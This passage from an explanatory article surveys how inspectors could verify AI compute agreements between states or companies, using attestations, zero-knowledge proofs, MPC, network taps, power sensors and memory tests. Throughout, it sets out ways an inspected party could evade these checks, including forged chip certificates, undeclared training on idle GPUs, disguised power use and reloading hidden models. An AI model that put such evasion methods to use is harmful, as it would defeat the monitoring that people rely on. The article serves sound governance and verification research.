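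Many current models also write a long reasoning trace before they answer, and providers often hide it. Song lists the reasoning budget among the things a customer can't check, and describes a design that would prove a response together with its hidden reasoning, without revealing the reasoning. In tests on five models, the design's limits on rounding error never rejected an honest computation in about 3.8 million checks. This result doesn't show how long it would take to prove a 50,000-token trace.

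### When the inspected party owns the hardware

The hardest case is an agreement between rival states or companies to limit how they train or deploy AI. Here the prover is the side under inspection, and it owns the building, employs the guards and may have designed the chips. A state also has laboratories and intelligence services, and it can practise an attack for years on identical chips.

Suppose Chinese inspectors want to check an American data centre full of NVIDIA GPUs. Its attestations depend on keys that American companies control. If the US government persuaded or forced those companies to cooperate, they could certify a chip that exists only in software. The fake chip could sign a statement that it was serving an approved model while the real chips trained a new one.

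American inspectors would have the same problem with Chinese chips in a Chinese data centre. Baker and colleagues list Huawei among the companies that have built or announced a form of confidential computing. If the Chinese data centre used American chips instead, its owner would find it harder to get a false certificate, but could still open the servers and try to extract a key. The owner would also have to worry that the chips contained a back door for stealing its weights.

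Baker and colleagues describe what better chips would need, starting with secure boot, a feature that lets a chip run only approved system software. The chip's maker normally decides what to approve, but could hand this power to the verifier. Tampering, which includes turning secure boot off, would have to leave traces, and inspectors would have to look for them on randomly chosen chips. Baker and colleagues expect that attackers can defeat the versions of secure boot now on sale.

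The *AViD Workshop 2026* summary similarly concludes that attestations from a data centre's own hardware are probably not enough by themselves against a state that controls the data centre, and that measurements from outside are likely to be harder to manipulate in some ways. This seems right, because a signature made with a stolen key looks genuine.

MPC has one advantage between rivals, because two hostile states have strong reasons not to pool their shares. One state could enter a model's weights and the other secret test questions. But they would struggle to find a dealer they both trusted, so they would probably need a two-party system. A 300-token answer from a 405-billion-parameter model would take more than five months at the rate Das and colleagues project for BumbleBee, one such system.

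Two states could still use MPC for very small computations. For example, companies could enter their monthly chip-hours as secret shares, and the states could learn only whether the total exceeded an agreed limit. This would take some additions and one comparison. The result would be unreliable if a company entered a false number.

### Work that nobody declares

A zero-knowledge proof covers only the work the prover chooses to declare. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 GPUs, and its owner says that 60,000 serve customers and the rest are idle. The owner could prove every answer from the 60,000, and every proof would pass even if the other 40,000 were training a forbidden model.

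Razzaq reports that Anthropic suggests regulators could use its proofs to confirm that hardware is serving inference, in support of rules on the pace of AI development. Proofs can't do this alone, because a regulator would also have to know that the proven inference took up all the hardware's time. Anthropic presents the proofs only as a possible part of a larger set of tools for checking such rules.

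Baker and colleagues point out that a state that wants to cheat will look for the inspectors' weakest check. If inspectors would catch 99% of false declarations but only 20% of hidden data centres, the state would build a hidden data centre and have an 80% chance of escaping detection, even if proofs of inference improved.

Even in a known data centre, inspectors can't easily tell how much work is missing from the declarations. Suppose 10,000 GPUs can each do 10¹⁵ operations per second, and generating text for customers uses 30% of that capacity. Over 30 days, the unused capacity comes to about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, enough for a large training run. A secret job couldn't use all of it, since the customers' work also occupies the chips' memory, but inspectors would need to know how much of it the job could use. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable use of a cluster as an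 open research problem.

Their proposals cover only large-scale work, which they define as thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Running a dangerous model for a few users takes far fewer chips and could escape notice. Large-scale work also doesn't need all its chips in one place. In the 2025 Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will be able to spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. If they are right, inspectors can't look only for giant data centres.

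### Checks from outside the chip

The main studies propose using equipment that both sides can examine, so neither has to trust the other's AI chips. Baker and colleagues suggest small clusters that both sides guard, and Harack and colleagues propose a mutually verified data centre. The inspected side would declare its models, data and code and send encrypted copies of selected parts to the shared cluster. The cluster would repeat a random sample of the work and run any agreed tests. Its connections would let in large amounts of data but let out only a verdict, such as "pass" or "fail".

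Recomputation takes far less GPU time than a proof. For a site with 100,000 GPUs serving customers, repeating 0.1% of the work would take about 100 GPUs of the same speed, while proving the same share at FlashProve's overhead would take about 7,200. But a proof lets the inspected side keep its weights on its own machines, whereas recomputation puts them in the shared cluster, where a flaw could expose them to the rival.

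The inspected side in this scheme could leave work out of its declarations. A network tap, which copies data as it passes between machines, addresses this gap. The tap could send the inspectors only hashes of the data, and they could later demand the original data for some of them. The inspected side would have to enter that data into the shared cluster, which would check that it matched both the hash and the declared work.

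Taps can also expose training by measuring how much data moves. A server generating 50 tokens per second for each of 1,000 users sends out roughly 200 kilobytes per second. A full set of gradients for a trillion-parameter model, at one byte each, is a terabyte and would take about two months to send at that rate. Developers can compress gradients and exchange them less often, so limiting the link's speed would slow secret training but might not prevent it.

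Power sensors provide less detail. According to the *AViD Workshop 2026*, researchers have begun measuring the power use of AI chips to identify broad types of work. The lack of detail is partly an advantage, because power readings reveal little about a model's design, but it also makes cheating easier. If the readings can't distinguish 95,000 busy chips from 100,000, they could miss secret work on 5,000 chips. An operator might also disguise forbidden work by making its power use resemble that of ordinary inference.

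At the workshop, Mauricio Baker outlined a way to detect a secret model in a server's memory. Inspectors fill the memory with random data and then request randomly chosen pieces of it, allowing too little time to fetch them from elsewhere. To keep a secret model in memory, the server would have had to discard some of the random data. If a server with 640 gigabytes of memory hid a 100-gigabyte model, each request would have about a 16% chance of hitting a missing piece, and 30 requests would have a 99% chance of exposing the model.

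This test shows what was in memory at one moment. The operator could copy the secret model back from a disk afterwards, so inspectors would have to repeat the test or watch the connections. The test also interrupts the server's normal work. However, it might work on existing AI chips without modification.

Baker and colleagues add three methods that use people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. These can uncover a hidden building as well as a false declaration, but their success depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. With network taps, sensors and security features in chips, they make up six layers of verification. Baker and colleagues think each layer could eventually check a whole agreement alone, and that several together would compensate for failures in individual layers. If three layers each had an independent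 30% chance of missing a violation, all three would miss it less than 3% of the time. But a state that can bribe inspectors might defeat several layers at once, so the real chance of all three missing it could be much higher.

### Limits between companies

Rival companies could start with weaker checks than rival states, because courts and regulators can punish a company that lies. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each AI company keep a record of everything its chips do, measured in GPU-hours. People and AI systems would decide which entries count as work to make AI more capable. The company might publish the totals every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. In their example, the share of computing used for this work falls from 66% to 20% under an agreement to slow down.

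Dean and Larsen say their basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because an agreement would give companies a strong motive to cheat. They think further measures could keep the error to about 6%. For a company with 100,000 GPUs, that is 6,000 GPUs, and using that many for several months is large-scale work by Baker and colleagues' definition. The scheme could therefore show that a company had cut its research sharply, but a substantial training run could still fit within the error.

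Two of the loopholes that worry Dean and Larsen most are computing that a company does elsewhere and research that it reports in the wrong category. Cryptography doesn't help much with the second, because a proof can show that a model wrote a million answers but not whether they went to customers or into the next model's training data. Dean and Larsen therefore ask companies to report separately how much of their computing for customers produces text that the companies later train on.

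An agreement could avoid some of these judgements by allowing only inference from approved models. Inspectors would then look for any work that wasn't approved inference, which is simpler than checking whether a training run stayed within its limits. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, notes growing interest in this approach and cites the AI 2040 plan, which would verify inference first and training later. Lui warns against putting most technical and political effort into inference-only verification. Verifying training would let some of it continue, which companies and states might accept more readily than a complete halt.

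### New chips, retrofits or proofs

The proposals differ most in how much hardware states would have to build before they could rely on the results.

| Approach | What has to happen first | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Design and vet new features, then replace insecure chips | Neither side may trust the manufacturer |
| Network taps and sensors | Build devices that both sides can inspect, and install them | Nobody has shown that the analysis withstands a determined cheat |
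| Proofs of declared work | Convert models to a form the prover can handle | Undeclared work remains invisible |
| Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence | Make legal and diplomatic arrangements | Loyal staff may keep a secret |

Baker and colleagues say new chips would give inspectors the most detailed view, but manufacturers would have to adopt the designs, and old chips would remain in use for years. They think devices outside the chip may be the best way to make existing hardware verifiable. Some of these devices would fit existing data centres, though the strongest kinds of network tap need redesigned hardware next to the chips.

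Harack and colleagues think inspectors could verify rules on AI training and use in data centres within a few years, if states made a serious effort to install special-purpose verification hardware and set up the shared data centre. They don't think inspectors could do this today. For AI in weapons, they expect verification to remain limited even after five years of work.

Some researchers at the workshop wanted to avoid retrofits because installing equipment takes time and money and could introduce new security risks. Proofs already run on ordinary GPUs, and one group there described real-time proofs for frontier models as increasingly plausible in the coming years. Such proofs would shorten the wait for checks on declared inference. Finding undeclared computation would still require taps, sensors or inspectors, so better cryptography alone wouldn't make an agreement verifiable.

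In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), David (in Somerville), a blogger who doesn't claim expertise, writes that the technical tools aren't ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down, with inspectors and satellites confirming that they stayed off. The tools could later let the data centres reopen for permitted work. On this view, a state can sign an agreement without waiting for new hardware, but each year of delay in building the hardware makes the agreement more expensive to keep.
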